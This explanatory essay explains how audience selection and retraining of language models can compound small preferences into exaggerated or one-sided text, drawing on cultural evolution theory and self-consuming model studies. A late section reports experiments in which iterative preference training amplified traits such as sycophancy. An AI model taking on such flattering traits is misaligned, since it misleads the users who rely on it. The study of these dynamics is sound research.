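# Which distortions accumulate when audiences repeatedly select AI text

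## The selection loop and cultural attraction theory

Language models write many of the news summaries, product descriptions, advice pages and social media posts that people read. Readers click on, rate, share and buy from some of these texts and skip others. Publishers and developers keep more of what did well, and some of it becomes training material for later models. This cycle of writing, audience selection and training is the *selection loop*, and one full pass through it is a *round*. Each round starts from the results of the last, so a slight preference among readers, including a preference for inaccurate text, can grow into a large change in what models write.

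Writers disagree about which inaccuracies would build up. Some expect alarming falsehoods, and others expect flattering and persuasive ones. Another group expects text to lose its caveats, sources and variety, while sceptics doubt that audiences favour falsehood more than slightly. Much of the relevant theory predates language models. Psychologists have studied how stories change as people retell them since the 1930s, and since the 1990s a school of anthropologists and cognitive scientists has argued that these changes tend to go in particular directions.

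### One summary, one round

Suppose researchers follow several thousand adults for ten years. Of those who ate processed meat every day, 12 in 1,000 developed a heart condition, compared with 10 in 1,000 of those who rarely ate it. The researchers add that the daily meat-eaters also smoked more, so the meat may not be the cause. A health website asks a language model for a summary and receives four drafts.

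The plain draft gives both figures, repeats the warning about smoking and links to the study. The percentage draft has the headline "Daily processed meat raises heart risk by 20 per cent". The arithmetic is right, since 12 is a fifth more than 10, but the draft omits the warning about smoking, the low absolute numbers and the link, and it presents an association as a cause. The bacon draft opens by claiming that breakfast could be killing you, and adds that doctors now urge everyone to give up bacon, though no doctor in the study did. The comforting draft reports only that 988 of every 1,000 daily meat-eaters never developed the condition, and omits the comparison group.

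The website shows each draft to some of its readers, and the percentage draft and the bacon draft get the most clicks. The editor deletes the bacon draft as untrue and leaves the percentage draft on the front page. Other sites copy it, and a year later a developer collects all those pages as training text. That text contains the bare phrase "raises risk by" more often than a pair of absolute figures, so the resulting model uses the phrase when somebody asks for a summary of a study on sugar. The readers clicked on what looked interesting, and neither they nor the editor or developer set out to mislead anyone.

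*Distortion* means any change that makes a text a worse guide to the facts. The drafts contain its main forms: an invented claim (the doctors' urging), an exaggeration (the deadly breakfast), a lost caveat (about smoking), a lost source (the omitted link) and a one-sided omission (the comparison group).

Two processes affected the summary. *Selection* changes which texts are common, because people choose some more often than others. The clicks made the percentage draft common without changing its wording. *Transformation* changes the content of a text when a person or a model retells, summarises or regenerates it. Transformation happened when the model turned the study into a draft, and again when the later model wrote about sugar.

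### Three routes from an audience to a model

Audiences influence a language model most directly through ratings. The model first learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. At that stage it can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on human preferences. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to build a second model, the reward model, which gives higher scores to the kinds of answer people preferred. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty usually keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, and some also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary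 users. The score, called the *reward*, represents how much an audience likes a text. It measures accuracy only to the extent that raters can recognise accuracy and care about it. For example, a rater who does not open the heart study cannot see that the percentage draft leaves out the smoking.

The second route is publication. Developers gather training text from the web, which includes text that earlier models wrote. Pages that people share and copy appear in more places, so developers are more likely to collect them. No one on this route has to judge the quality of the text. A reader's click on the percentage draft counts even if the reader thinks it is badly written.

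The third route begins before publication, when a writer asks a model for five versions and posts one, often under a human name. The posted version reaches later models when a developer collects it. Unlike the other choosers, the writer may know the subject and has a reputation to lose, and both differences matter for accuracy. Writers also choose with their readers in mind, so readers' preferences can influence the choice before any reader has seen the text.

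### Cultural attraction theory

People have told Little Red Riding Hood for centuries, mostly from memory, and tellers alter what they heard. In *Cultural Attractors*, the anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2011) explains that the tale survives because these alterations gather around preferred forms, so one teller's change tends to cancel another's. Such a form is an *attractor*, meaning that retold content tends to move towards it wherever it started. If small changes simply accumulated, the tale should have become unrecognizable long ago. A version that ends when the wolf eats the child would be easier to remember, but Sperber guesses that a person who had heard only that version would either not retell it (selection) or add a happy ending (attraction).

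Sperber first set out the theory in a 1996 book, arguing against Richard Dawkins's idea of the meme, a unit of culture that copies itself much as a gene does. *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture* (Sperber, 1996), his summary of the book, treats imitation and communication as processes of transformation. An exact copy is the limiting case of no transformation, so the theory must explain why anything stays stable.

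Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, distinguish the preservative and constructive sides of transmission. A student taking notes at a lecture writes a word correctly even if the lecturer misspelled it, because she builds it from what she knows. A child learning the word "red" moves towards the shade that human colour vision makes most salient, rather than settling on the first sample she saw or the average of all samples. Other children arrive at the same shade because they share that colour vision.

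A calculation in the same paper shows how far this can go without selection. English speakers borrowed the Latin word "data" and pronounced it either "dar-ta" or "day-ta". In the calculation, each use of "dar-ta" produces 5 uses of "dar-ta" and 4 of "day-ta" at the next step, while each use of "day-ta" produces 5 of "day-ta" and only 0.1 of "dar-ta". Both pronunciations reproduce themselves equally well, but speakers convert "dar-ta" into "day-ta" far more often than the reverse. As a result, even if "day-ta" starts as a tiny minority, it makes up 86 per cent of uses after 40 steps. By the same arithmetic, if writers of health summaries often turn "is linked to" into "causes" and seldom do the opposite, "causes" will become the more common wording even among readers who like both equally.

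Claidière and colleagues insist that the word "attractor" describes a statistical pattern, and that the explanation lies in the *factors of attraction* behind it. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, distinguish two broad kinds. Psychological factors are the abilities, preferences, beliefs and memories of the individuals involved, while ecological factors lie in their shared environment, which includes materials, artefacts and other people's speech and writing. Some cases involve both. Claidière and Sperber (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Cultural Attractors*, give the example of dry stone walling, a technique found around the world. Builders learn it partly by imitation and instruction, but its stability also owes much to gravity and the available stone.

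Both kinds of factor act on the heart study. Sperber observes that round numbers are easy to remember, which is a psychological reason for an increase of 19.3 per cent to become 20. A display that cuts headlines off after a few words and a ranking by clicks are both ecological reasons for the caveat to disappear. The distinction matters in practice because a website can change its display more easily than how its readers remember.

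Like a person retelling a story, a language model reconstructs content. It composes a new text each time, apart from passages it has memorised, and its training makes some forms more probable than others. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, a paper on AI systems that pass content back and forth between words and pictures, compares their drift with the drift in human retelling. Whether models drift towards the same forms as people is a separate empirical question.

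### Selection against transformation

The older and larger school of cultural evolution gives priority to selection. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, like Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman before them, adapted the mathematics of population genetics to culture. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) illustrates this school's view with parents who survey the baby names in use, pick one and pass it on unchanged. A central term is *content bias*, a tendency to notice, remember, believe or pass on some kinds of content more than others. Boyd and Richerson treat it as a force of selection, but their models also include "guided variation", in which individuals alter a trait in a preferred direction before passing it on.

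A hypothetical example shows how selection and transformation combine. Suppose two summaries score 0 and 2 for exaggeration, averaging 1. If readers share the exaggerated one three times as often, the average among shared copies is 1.5. If a model then rewrites each copy and adds 0.2 to its score, the average becomes 1.7. Selection contributed 0.5 of the rise and transformation 0.2. Evolutionary theorists express this division with the Price equation, which has one term for each process. However, Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, warns that when selection is strong, the transformation term also reflects other influences.

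Mesoudi's simulations show that the final result does not reveal whether selection or transformation caused it. Each member of a population holds a value between 0 and 100, starting near 10. With probability *s*, a new member copies the highest value in the previous generation; otherwise it copies a member at random. It then transforms the value by a random amount, which can be skewed upwards. Copying the highest value moves the population to the top of the scale, and so does skewed transformation alone. A rise in alarming summaries would therefore be compatible with readers who prefer alarm, with models that add it, or with both. Selection works faster in a larger population because there is more variety to choose from, while transformation proceeds at the same speed in any population. By that reasoning, a publisher who generates fifty drafts instead of five increases the variety available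 for selection but does not change the model's own slant.

The schools have also argued over whether selection or attraction wins when the two conflict. Joseph Henrich and Boyd built a model, which Acerbi and Mesoudi retell, of beliefs about the moon. People's ideas drift towards one of two attractors, the belief that the moon has intentions or the belief that it is a big rock, and people prefer to learn from those closer to the second belief. Everyone ends up believing the moon is a rock, however strong the drift towards the other belief, so selection wins. Claidière and Sperber replied that the model is circular, because the favoured belief coincides with one of the attractors. If people most admire a mixed view, the population settles at whichever attractor is nearer to it. They also objected that real attraction is probabilistic, so individuals can escape it. Their reply implies that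 the form raters like best may never become common in the selection loop. Raters might prefer a summary with one short caveat, for example, while the language model's rewriting tends towards either no caveats or a long paragraph of them.

Acerbi and colleagues went further and simulated a population with neither faithful copying nor selection. They placed 100 items at random in a square and, at each step, replaced each one with a new item that tended to lie nearer the centre. The population gathered there and stayed. In a second simulation, they mixed this convergent change with copying that had small random errors and no preference for any content. More faithful copying strengthened the convergence, because items that had come near the centre were less likely to stray out again.

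Sperber and Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, considered much of their disagreement with Richerson and Boyd only apparent. Part of the dispute is over terminology. Claidière and colleagues count selection as a special case of attraction, whereas Acerbi and Mesoudi prefer to reserve "attraction" for transformation, and Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, found four different uses of the term. Claidière and Sperber now describe it as common ground that both processes can play a role, but their relative importance is still disputed. The two sides also differ over what people are doing when culture spreads. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, answers for the attraction side that transmission relies mainly on mechanisms such as argument and selective trust, whose function may not be faithful reproduction.

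The answer may differ by domain. Mesoudi's best example of selection is the violin's sound hole, which changed from a circle in the tenth century to the modern f-shape in the eighteenth. The changes were small and undirected, like slips of the knife, and makers copied the instruments that happened to sound better. When two nineteenth-century makers designed new shapes from scientific principles, the results sounded worse. Selection can therefore lead to a form that nobody would have thought of. A selection loop could likewise lead to a misleading phrasing that works on readers but that no writer intended.

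Sperber excluded techniques of strict replication, such as printing and internet forwarding, from his argument. That exception covers much of what readers do in the selection loop. A person who presses a share button reproduces the text exactly, so readers select texts but hardly transform them, and the model does most of the transforming. The loop therefore alternates between selection and transformation, and the simulation by Acerbi and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that exact copying by readers would by itself counteract a slant that the model adds.

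Acerbi and Mesoudi point out that whether a change counts as transformation or selection also depends on the size of the unit. When the heart summary loses its caveat, that is a transformation if the unit is the whole summary, but selection against one sentence if the unit is the sentence. People in the selection loop mostly choose among whole texts, so the whole text is the more natural unit.

### Experiments that pass a text along

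The standard way to observe transformation is the *transmission chain*, in which each participant receives the previous one's version of a text and passes on their own. The method goes back to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who named it serial reproduction. In *Experiments on Remembering* (1932), a chapter of his book *Remembering*, he reasoned that many people in succession shape the final form of a rumour, a story or a decorative design in a group, so tests of one person's memory would miss their combined effect.

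A chain of retellings can reveal a bias that may not show up in a single retelling. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes an experiment with a story that mixed details for and against gender stereotypes. The first and second people in the chain still reproduced details that went against the stereotypes, but over longer chains the balance shifts toward details that fit them. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of the field by Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), lists advantages for stereotype-consistent, negative and social content among the main findings from such chains.

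Modern versions change one detail at a time. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, gave participants a short report of a disease outbreak in an invented hospital. In one version the likely source was contaminated faeces in the toilets; in the other the disease could spread by touch. Each chain had three people, who read the text and rewrote it as if for a friend, and coders counted how many of the original facts survived. Because the two versions were otherwise identical, any difference in that count points to the altered detail.

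Such chains are an imperfect guide to the selection loop. Mesoudi notes that most of them can detect only transformation, because participants must retell whatever they receive. They also usually give each person one source, whereas a model trains on a vast number of texts. Claidière and colleagues explain that averaging over many sources removes individual quirks without favouring any content. It does not remove an error that most of the sources share. The selection loop should therefore be less affected by random errors than a short chain of people, and more affected by errors in a common direction.

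Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas answered the objection about choice in 2014 by dividing transmission into three phases. Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, traces the idea to a distinction that Gordon Allport and Leo Postman drew in their 1947 work on rumour. In the *choose-to-receive* phase, a person notices a text and decides to read it. In *encode-and-retrieve*, they store the content in memory and later recall it. In *choose-to-transmit*, they decide whether to pass it on. The same content can do well in one phase and badly in another. For example, people may read and remember a lurid story that they would be embarrassed to share.

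The routes of the selection loop involve these phases to different degrees. A reader chooses to receive a text by clicking on its headline and to transmit it by sharing, which Acerbi stresses requires neither memory nor even understanding. A paid rater reads and judges whatever is shown, without having to remember or repeat it. A writer who picks one of five drafts chooses what to transmit while seeing the alternatives. Human recall, which most transmission chain experiments measure, plays the smallest part because the model does the retelling.

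### Attractive content and false content

In the theory, an attractor can be true or false. The student's corrected spelling is an attractor that is right. Bloodletting appears to be an attractor too, though the practice probably harmed patients. Mesoudi cites experiments in which several retellings distorted descriptions of accidental cuts into stories of bloodletting as a cure. Content biases can also favor either true or false information. Stubbersfield reviews evidence that people more readily believe information about hazards than information about benefits. This bias helps an accurate flood warning as much as an invented one.

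Whether a bias for threats produces falsehood depends on which texts readers can choose from. Suppose 5 of 100 health studies found something alarming, and every summary matches its study. Readers who favour threats will push the 5 alarming summaries to the top, but each summary they read will be accurate. The selection is still lopsided, which can cause a distortion later, when a model condenses the popular summaries into an overview and leaves out the 95 reassuring studies.

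If exaggerating takes little effort, the other 95 studies can also yield alarming summaries, and the same bias that favored 5 true warnings favors 95 false ones. The supply of true alarming findings is limited by what researchers find, but a language model can produce an alarming version of any study in seconds. The remaining deterrent is the risk of being caught, which differs by route. A writer who posts a false draft under their own name may lose readers' trust, while a reader who clicks on it loses only a minute. In preference training, an exaggeration lowers the reward only if raters notice it and mind.

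## How small preferences compound over many rounds

A rater who misses an exaggeration, or does not mind it, may like the exaggerated version only slightly better than the accurate one. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) modeled the selection loop mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* to find out what such preferences do over many rounds. Their motivating example is the image service Midjourney, which answers each request with four images, from which the user picks one to enlarge. The public training set JourneyDB includes only the enlarged images. A writer who asks a language model for five versions and posts one makes the same kind of choice.

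### The retraining rule

In each round, the model produces K texts independently and the audience picks one. A new model then trains on the texts that audiences picked. The audience's chance of picking a text x is proportional to the text's *weight*, e^r(x), where r(x) is its reward and e is about 2.718. Psychologists and economists have long used this rule for people who usually, but not always, choose the option they like better. If two texts have weights of 1.2 and 1, readers who see them side by side pick the first 1.2/2.2 of the time, or about 55 per cent.

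The share of a text in the next training set follows from counting. Any one of the K places holds text x with probability p(x), which is the text's current share of the model's output. Once there, x wins with a probability equal to its own weight divided by the total weight of all K candidates. Since there are K places it could win from,

new share of x = p(x) × average of [ K × weight of x ÷ (weight of x + weights of the K − 1 rivals) ]

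where the average runs over all the sets of rivals the model might produce. When K is large, lucky and unlucky draws of rivals cancel out, and the total weight comes close to K times the average weight of the model's output. K then drops out of the formula:

new share of x = p(x) × weight of x ÷ average weight

Each round therefore multiplies a text's share by its weight relative to the average. Texts above the average spread and texts below it shrink.

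This result assumes an ideal learner, meaning a new model that produces every text exactly as often as it occurred in the training data. It also assumes that reward can be any function of the text, so the formula stays the same whether reward rises with accuracy, falls with it or is unrelated to it.

### From 5 per cent to 67 per cent

Suppose a model writes only two kinds of health summary. The exaggerated kind makes up 5 per cent of its output and has a weight of 1.2, and the accurate kind has a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.05 × 1.2 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.01, so after one round with large K the exaggerated share rises to 5 × 1.2/1.01, or 5.9 per cent, an increase few people would notice.

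Changes over many rounds are easier to follow using the odds, the ratio of exaggerated to accurate summaries. The average weight affects both kinds equally, so each round multiplies the odds by 1.2. The odds start at 5 to 95, or 0.053. Ten rounds multiply them by 6.2, which raises the share of exaggerated summaries to 25 per cent, and twenty rounds multiply them by 38, which raises it to 67 per cent. The share grows fastest near an even split, gaining 4.5 percentage points in a round that starts there, compared with less than one point in the first round.

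The size of the preference determines how many rounds this takes. The exaggerated kind reaches half of all output after four to five rounds with a weight of 2, about 16 with 1.2, about 60 with 1.05, and about 150 with 1.02. If a round means a new generation of models trained on the web, 150 rounds is longer than anyone can usefully forecast. If it means a weekly update from users' ratings, 150 rounds take about three years. The direction depends only on which kind has the higher weight. If the accurate summaries had the weight of 1.2 instead, the exaggerated share would fall from 5 per cent to below 1 per cent in ten rounds.

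### Why reward rises and variety vanishes

The average weight of the model's output rises every round, by an amount that depends on how much the weights differ. Large-K selection gives each text a new share proportional to its old share times its weight, so the new average is the average of the squared weights divided by the old average. The increase is therefore the variance of the weights divided by the old average. In the example, the average rises from 1.01 by 0.0019/1.01, to about 1.012. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that the average rises by at least this much for large K. Ferbach and colleagues have a weaker lower bound for any K, which is (K − 1)/K times the variance divided by the highest possible weight.

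Repeated selection also reduces variety. The average weight can never exceed the highest weight, so its increases must shrink toward zero, which requires the variance of the weights to do the same. In the limit, the model writes only the texts that had the highest reward at the start. The rule multiplies the probabilities of equally liked texts by the same factor, so if two exaggerations tie for the highest reward, both survive in their original proportions, while an accurate summary that readers like slightly less disappears.

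Choosing from few candidates slows this compounding. A text's weight is part of the total it competes against, and when K is 2 it makes up about half of that total, so a heavier text gains only about half the advantage. Under the exact formula for pairs, the share of exaggerated texts is 11 per cent after ten rounds and 23 per cent after twenty, instead of 25 and 67 per cent. No text's share can grow more than K-fold in a single round.

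Ferbach and colleagues also linked selection loops to ordinary preference training, which penalizes moving away from the starting model with a strength, β, that developers choose. The best possible result of this training multiplies each text's original share by e^(r/β), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. A selection loop with large K multiplies the share by e^r in every round, or by e^(tr) after t rounds, so the two results match when β = 1/t. Twenty rounds therefore have the same effect as one course of preference training with a penalty of 0.05. Developers who train on ratings can test the effect of the penalty they choose, but when text reaches later models through the web, nobody sets the penalty, and it weakens with each round.

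### Reference data and the point where the loop takes over

Real training sets also contain text from outside the loop. Suppose that 5 per cent of this outside text is exaggerated and that the loop supplies half of each round's training text. The new exaggerated share is then the average of 5 per cent and the exaggerated share of the selected text. Over repeated rounds, the new share settles at about 6 per cent. If the loop supplies 90 per cent of the training text, it settles near 46 per cent.

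| Training text from the loop | Loop fraction × weight | Final exaggerated share, reference data 5% exaggerated | Final exaggerated share, reference data wholly accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 6% | 0% |
| 70% | 0.84 | 9% | 0% |
| 80% | 0.96 | 15% | 0% |
| 90% | 1.08 | 46% | 40% |
| 95% | 1.14 | 72% | 70% |
| 100% | 1.20 | 100% | 100% |

The second column explains the difference. While exaggeration is rare, the average weight is close to 1, so 100 exaggerated summaries lead to about 100 × loop fraction × weight exaggerated summaries in the next round. At a loop fraction of 50 per cent, 100 become 60, then 36, then about 22. Each batch dies out, and exaggeration persists only because the reference data keep adding more. At 90 per cent, 100 become 108, so exaggeration spreads until it is common enough to raise the average weight, which reduces its advantage.

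The dividing line lies at a loop fraction of 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, with a weight of 1.2, at 50 per cent with a weight of 2, and at 95 per cent with a weight of 1.05. The last column of the table shows the effect of wholly accurate reference data when the model's first outputs contained some exaggeration. Below the line, such data eventually remove the exaggeration. Above it, the loop sustains some exaggeration by itself, so at a loop fraction of 90 per cent accurate data only lower the final share from 46 to 40 per cent. The share takes many rounds to reach its final level. At the same loop fraction, it is 15 per cent after ten rounds and 28 per cent after twenty.

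Zhao and colleagues derived the general formula for large K. A text's final share equals (its share of the reference data × the reference fraction) ÷ (1 − loop fraction × its weight ÷ final average weight). As the denominator approaches zero, a text that is rare in the reference data becomes common in the output.

Zhao and colleagues showed that the loop of selection and retraining settles at a single outcome, whatever its starting point, if reference data make up more than 1 − 1/K of the training text, where K is the number of texts readers choose among. That means more than half when readers choose between two texts and more than 80 per cent when they choose among five. Ferbach and colleagues had already proved that, under the same condition, the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data. It is still unknown whether the loop always settles with less reference data.

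Reference data also make the outcome less sensitive to small changes in readers' preferences. Without them, a version with a weight of 1.01 eventually replaces one with a weight of 1, and a slight shift in preferences would completely reverse the result. If half the training text were reference data, the same shift would barely change each version's final share.

### Where the exaggerations come from

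Selection can only multiply what the model already writes. If no summary is exaggerated at the start, a preference for exaggeration has no effect in the calculations so far. Transformation can supply the missing material, and the Price equation shows how much each process contributes. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it in a few lines. Give each text a value z, here 1 if it is exaggerated and 0 if it is accurate, so that the average of z is the exaggerated share. Divide each weight by the average weight to get a relative weight. Then

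change in the average of z = covariance of relative weight and z + average of (relative weight × change in z during retelling)

The covariance term measures selection and is positive when texts with a higher z tend to have higher weights. The other term measures transformation. Changes in popular texts count more in this term because more of the next round descends from them.

If the model in the 5 per cent example also turns 1 in every 100 accurate summaries into an exaggerated one when it retells them, the share of exaggerated summaries rises from 5 to 6.9 per cent in the first round. Selection adds 0.94 percentage points, and transformation adds another 0.94 by converting 1 per cent of the remaining accurate summaries.

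Selection and invention together produce far more exaggeration over time than either does alone. If no text is exaggerated at the start, selection alone keeps the exaggerated share at zero, and invention alone, at 1 in 100 retellings, raises it to 18 per cent after twenty rounds. Together they raise it to 69 per cent, about as high as in the original example, which started at 5 per cent and had no invention. Making the model more careful by cutting the invention rate to 1 in 1,000 retellings only delays the point at which exaggerated text makes up half of all output, from round 16 to round 29.

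Transformation can also outweigh an audience's preference for accuracy. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, during which songs gradually became simpler and more predictable. As in Mesoudi's simulations, selection alone and transformation alone gave almost the same result. So did a third version, in which learners preferred teachers with complex songs but forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway.

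Suppose readers are 0.9 times as likely to choose an exaggerated health summary as an accurate one, and the model exaggerates 1 in 20 of the accurate summaries it retells. Half the summaries eventually become exaggerated, even though readers favour accuracy in every round. If the model exaggerates 1 in 10, accurate summaries disappear. Predicting whether accuracy will spread therefore requires knowing how often the model distorts what it retells, as well as which version readers prefer.

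The Price equation describes a change that has already happened and does not predict the next one, as both Nettle and Gardner stress. It also requires knowing which texts descend from which. Nettle's singers each had five teachers, whereas a language model learns from millions of texts and its summaries have no identifiable parent texts. An investigator could still estimate the equation's two terms for the loop as a whole. Comparing a model's training text with its output would measure transformation, and comparing its output with the texts audiences chose would measure selection.

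### Audiences that differ and audiences that change

The calculations so far treat the whole audience as having one fixed taste. Zhao and colleagues added random variation between raters and within each rater's judgements. The average weight across raters then replaces the single weight, and the loop behaves as before, so random disagreement does not preserve variety.

In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) analysed a loop in which two audiences with opposed tastes each make a fixed fraction of the choices. They proved that, under certain conditions, the loop keeps a lasting mixture of both audiences' favourites without any reference data. If each audience has little liking for the other's favourites, each audience's share of the mixture is close to its share of the choices.

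A mixture of texts can last without being accurate. For example, two audiences of equal influence might prefer different summaries, one alarming and the other comforting. Each gives its favourite a weight of 2 and the other's favourite a weight of 1. The loop settles at half alarming and half comforting, which gives both audiences an average weight of 1.5. An accurate summary that both rate at 1.4 then dies out, while one that both rate at 1.6 takes over completely. An accurate summary can therefore win as a compromise, but only if both audiences like it nearly as much as their own favourite. Falahati and colleagues' proof rules this out by assuming that every text outside the two favoured groups loses ground.

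A company usually filters its model's output before the public chooses what to share, so two parties select in turn. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues proved that no repeated selection of this kind can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both parties equal influence and make the outcome independent of the starting point.

Audiences' tastes may also shift towards what the model produces, so readers who see many dramatic summaries may come to expect drama. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe each text by a list of features, such as tone or topic, and the audience's taste by a corresponding list. The reward measures how well the two lists agree. After each round, taste moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the model's new output.

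Without reference data, this loop has one possible end point for each kind of text, where the model produces only that kind and the audience has come to like exactly that. A kind provably locks in if it starts with a large enough share of output and tastes already lean far enough towards it. Even if the competing kinds have no features in common, the proof covers only a kind that starts with more than 87.5 per cent of output. In practice, a much smaller share may be enough. In the image experiments of Wei and colleagues, a class that started at about 10 per cent took over because the initial taste matched it perfectly.

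Enough reference data removes this dependence on history. Wei and colleagues proved that the model and the audience then move towards a single stable outcome wherever they began. Here too, the proof's condition is much stricter than the experiments needed. At a moderate sharpness of choice (a setting of 1 in their notation), the proof applies only when the loop supplies less than 0.3 per cent of training data. In the experiments, choice was far sharper, yet runs with different initial tastes still reached similar, nearly even mixtures when the loop supplied 10 per cent.

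The composition of the reference data mattered as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep four of ten image classes above 8 per cent each. An even mixture of all ten classes failed when it made up half of the training data. A mixture weighted towards the four succeeded with only a third, though it cost slightly more in total because its images were more expensive to collect.

### How trained models depart from the ideal

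Experiments with trained models confirm the direction of these effects more than their speed. Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes dominated the model's output within ten rounds. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it detected. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classes' shares of the output became steadily more unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Readers who choose text only for clarity could similarly make it less accurate, if inaccurate summaries tend to be clearer.

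Wei and colleagues used the same collection with a strong preference for aeroplanes, equivalent to a weight of about 148 to 1. The large-K rule would take aeroplanes from 10 per cent to about 94 per cent in one round, but the trained model took about 20 rounds to pass 95 per cent. Part of the delay is probably because the researchers kept 5,000 of every 10,000 images. If each image can be kept only once, no class can more than double its share in a round. With a weaker preference, equivalent to about 2.7 to 1, the classes stayed close to balanced for all 20 rounds, although the rule predicts a majority for aeroplanes within three. A weight of 1.2 might therefore build up much more slowly in practice than the worked example suggests. Choosing among ten candidates gave almost the same curve as choosing from an unlimited number, while choosing between two was slower.

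The researchers also ran the loop on text, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write news in four categories. When the loop started with a preference for sport, more than 90 per cent of the output was sport by the tenth round. Unlike an ideal learner, GPT-2 produced an uneven mixture even when the researchers trained it only on an even mixture of the four categories. In the Price equation's terms, the model added its own transformation. Rare forms also disappear by chance because training sets are finite. Models that train on one another's output can behave differently from a single model in a closed loop.

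Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested newer language models on traits such as sycophancy, hopelessness and superstitious optimism. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.) They gave a model a trait, then trained each successive model on the previous one's output, with no audience to choose among the texts. The retraining rule predicts no change in this case because every text has the same weight. Most traits stayed level or faded. Only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents showed a clear increase, and these increases were fragile. In a related experiment with question-and-answer training, one trait grew when the initial training set had 24 examples and nearly vanished when it had 26.

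Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues imitated users who always prefer the newer model by training the model in each round to favour its predecessor's answers over the original's. Traits then grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme. The penalty measured distance from the previous round's model, so the movement it permitted could add up over rounds, much as t rounds of selection add up to a penalty of 1/t. When the researchers restarted from the original model each round, the growth mostly disappeared. Restarting would make no difference to an ideal learner, which reproduces its training text wherever it begins, but it appears to limit the growth in the models developers train.

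When a trait grew strongly, the writing usually also got worse. The superstitiously optimistic model ended up writing little except lucky emoji, and other models fell into short, repetitive sentences. Roe and colleagues regard this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, since an extreme trait makes the text visibly worse. It is less of a deterrent to the distortions in the heart study, because a summary that drops the warning about smoking reads as fluently as one that keeps it.

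## The view that alarming falsehoods accumulate

The retraining rule multiplies whatever an audience prefers but does not specify what that is. Of the candidates, a preference for content about danger has the longest experimental record. On this view, people notice, believe, remember and pass on alarming content more readily than reassuring content, and ask for less evidence for it. A selection loop would therefore accumulate texts like the bacon draft of the heart study, which describes a deadly breakfast and includes invented doctors. The support for this view consists of an argument about the consequences of error and experiments with stories, product descriptions and news about real risks.

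### Why a doubtful warning can be worth believing

Suppose a villager hears that the nearest well is contaminated. Walking to another well takes an hour, and drinking contaminated water would make her ill for 100 hours. If the warning has a probability p of being true, she loses 100 × p hours on average by ignoring it and one hour by heeding it, so heeding it is better whenever p is above 1 per cent. If she hears fifty such warnings and one is true, she loses 50 hours by heeding them all and 100 by ignoring them all. She is better off believing every warning, even though 49 of the 50 are false.

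In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) use this reasoning to argue that natural selection made people more credulous about hazards than about benefits. They compare the mind to a smoke detector, which should go off when somebody burns toast because a false alarm does less harm than a missed fire. For benefits, they expect neither wrongly believing nor wrongly doubting to be consistently worse. If the villager hears of berries an hour's walk away that would save her three hours of gathering, the trip is worth making only if the tip has more than a one in three chance of being true. A larger saving would lower that threshold and a longer walk would raise it.

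The argument assumes that missed hazards harmed our ancestors more, on average, than needless precautions did. Fessler and colleagues support this by noting that ignoring a true warning could mean injury or death, whereas a needless precaution wasted time and energy, but they do not measure either harm.

Credulity also helps only while enough warnings are true. If somebody floods the village with false warnings until only 1 in 1,000 is true, heeding 1,000 of them takes 1,000 hours and prevents 100 hours of illness. Fessler and colleagues accept that credulity is less useful in a safe environment, and they suggest that people adjust it to how dangerous the world seems. In a selection loop that adjustment could go wrong, because people judge danger partly from what they read. More alarming text would make the world seem more dangerous, which would make the next alarming text easier to believe.

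To test whether people believe hazards more readily, the researchers worded each of ten facts as a hazard and as a benefit, much as one could report either that 12 in 1,000 daily meat-eaters developed a heart condition or that 988 did not. Each participant saw one version of every fact, along with six distracting statements, all presented as news excerpts, and rated how likely each was to be true on a scale from 1 to 7. The 202 participants gave the hazard versions an average of 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34. In a repeat with 977 people, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16.

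Since both versions express the same fact, knowledge of the subject cannot easily explain the gap. The gap is less than half a point, however, and all four averages lie near the middle of the scale, so participants were hardly gullible about hazards. In the larger sample, people who saw the world as dangerous believed claims about hazards slightly more (a standardised coefficient of 0.08), but Fessler and colleagues acknowledge that credulity might cause the sense of danger instead of the reverse.

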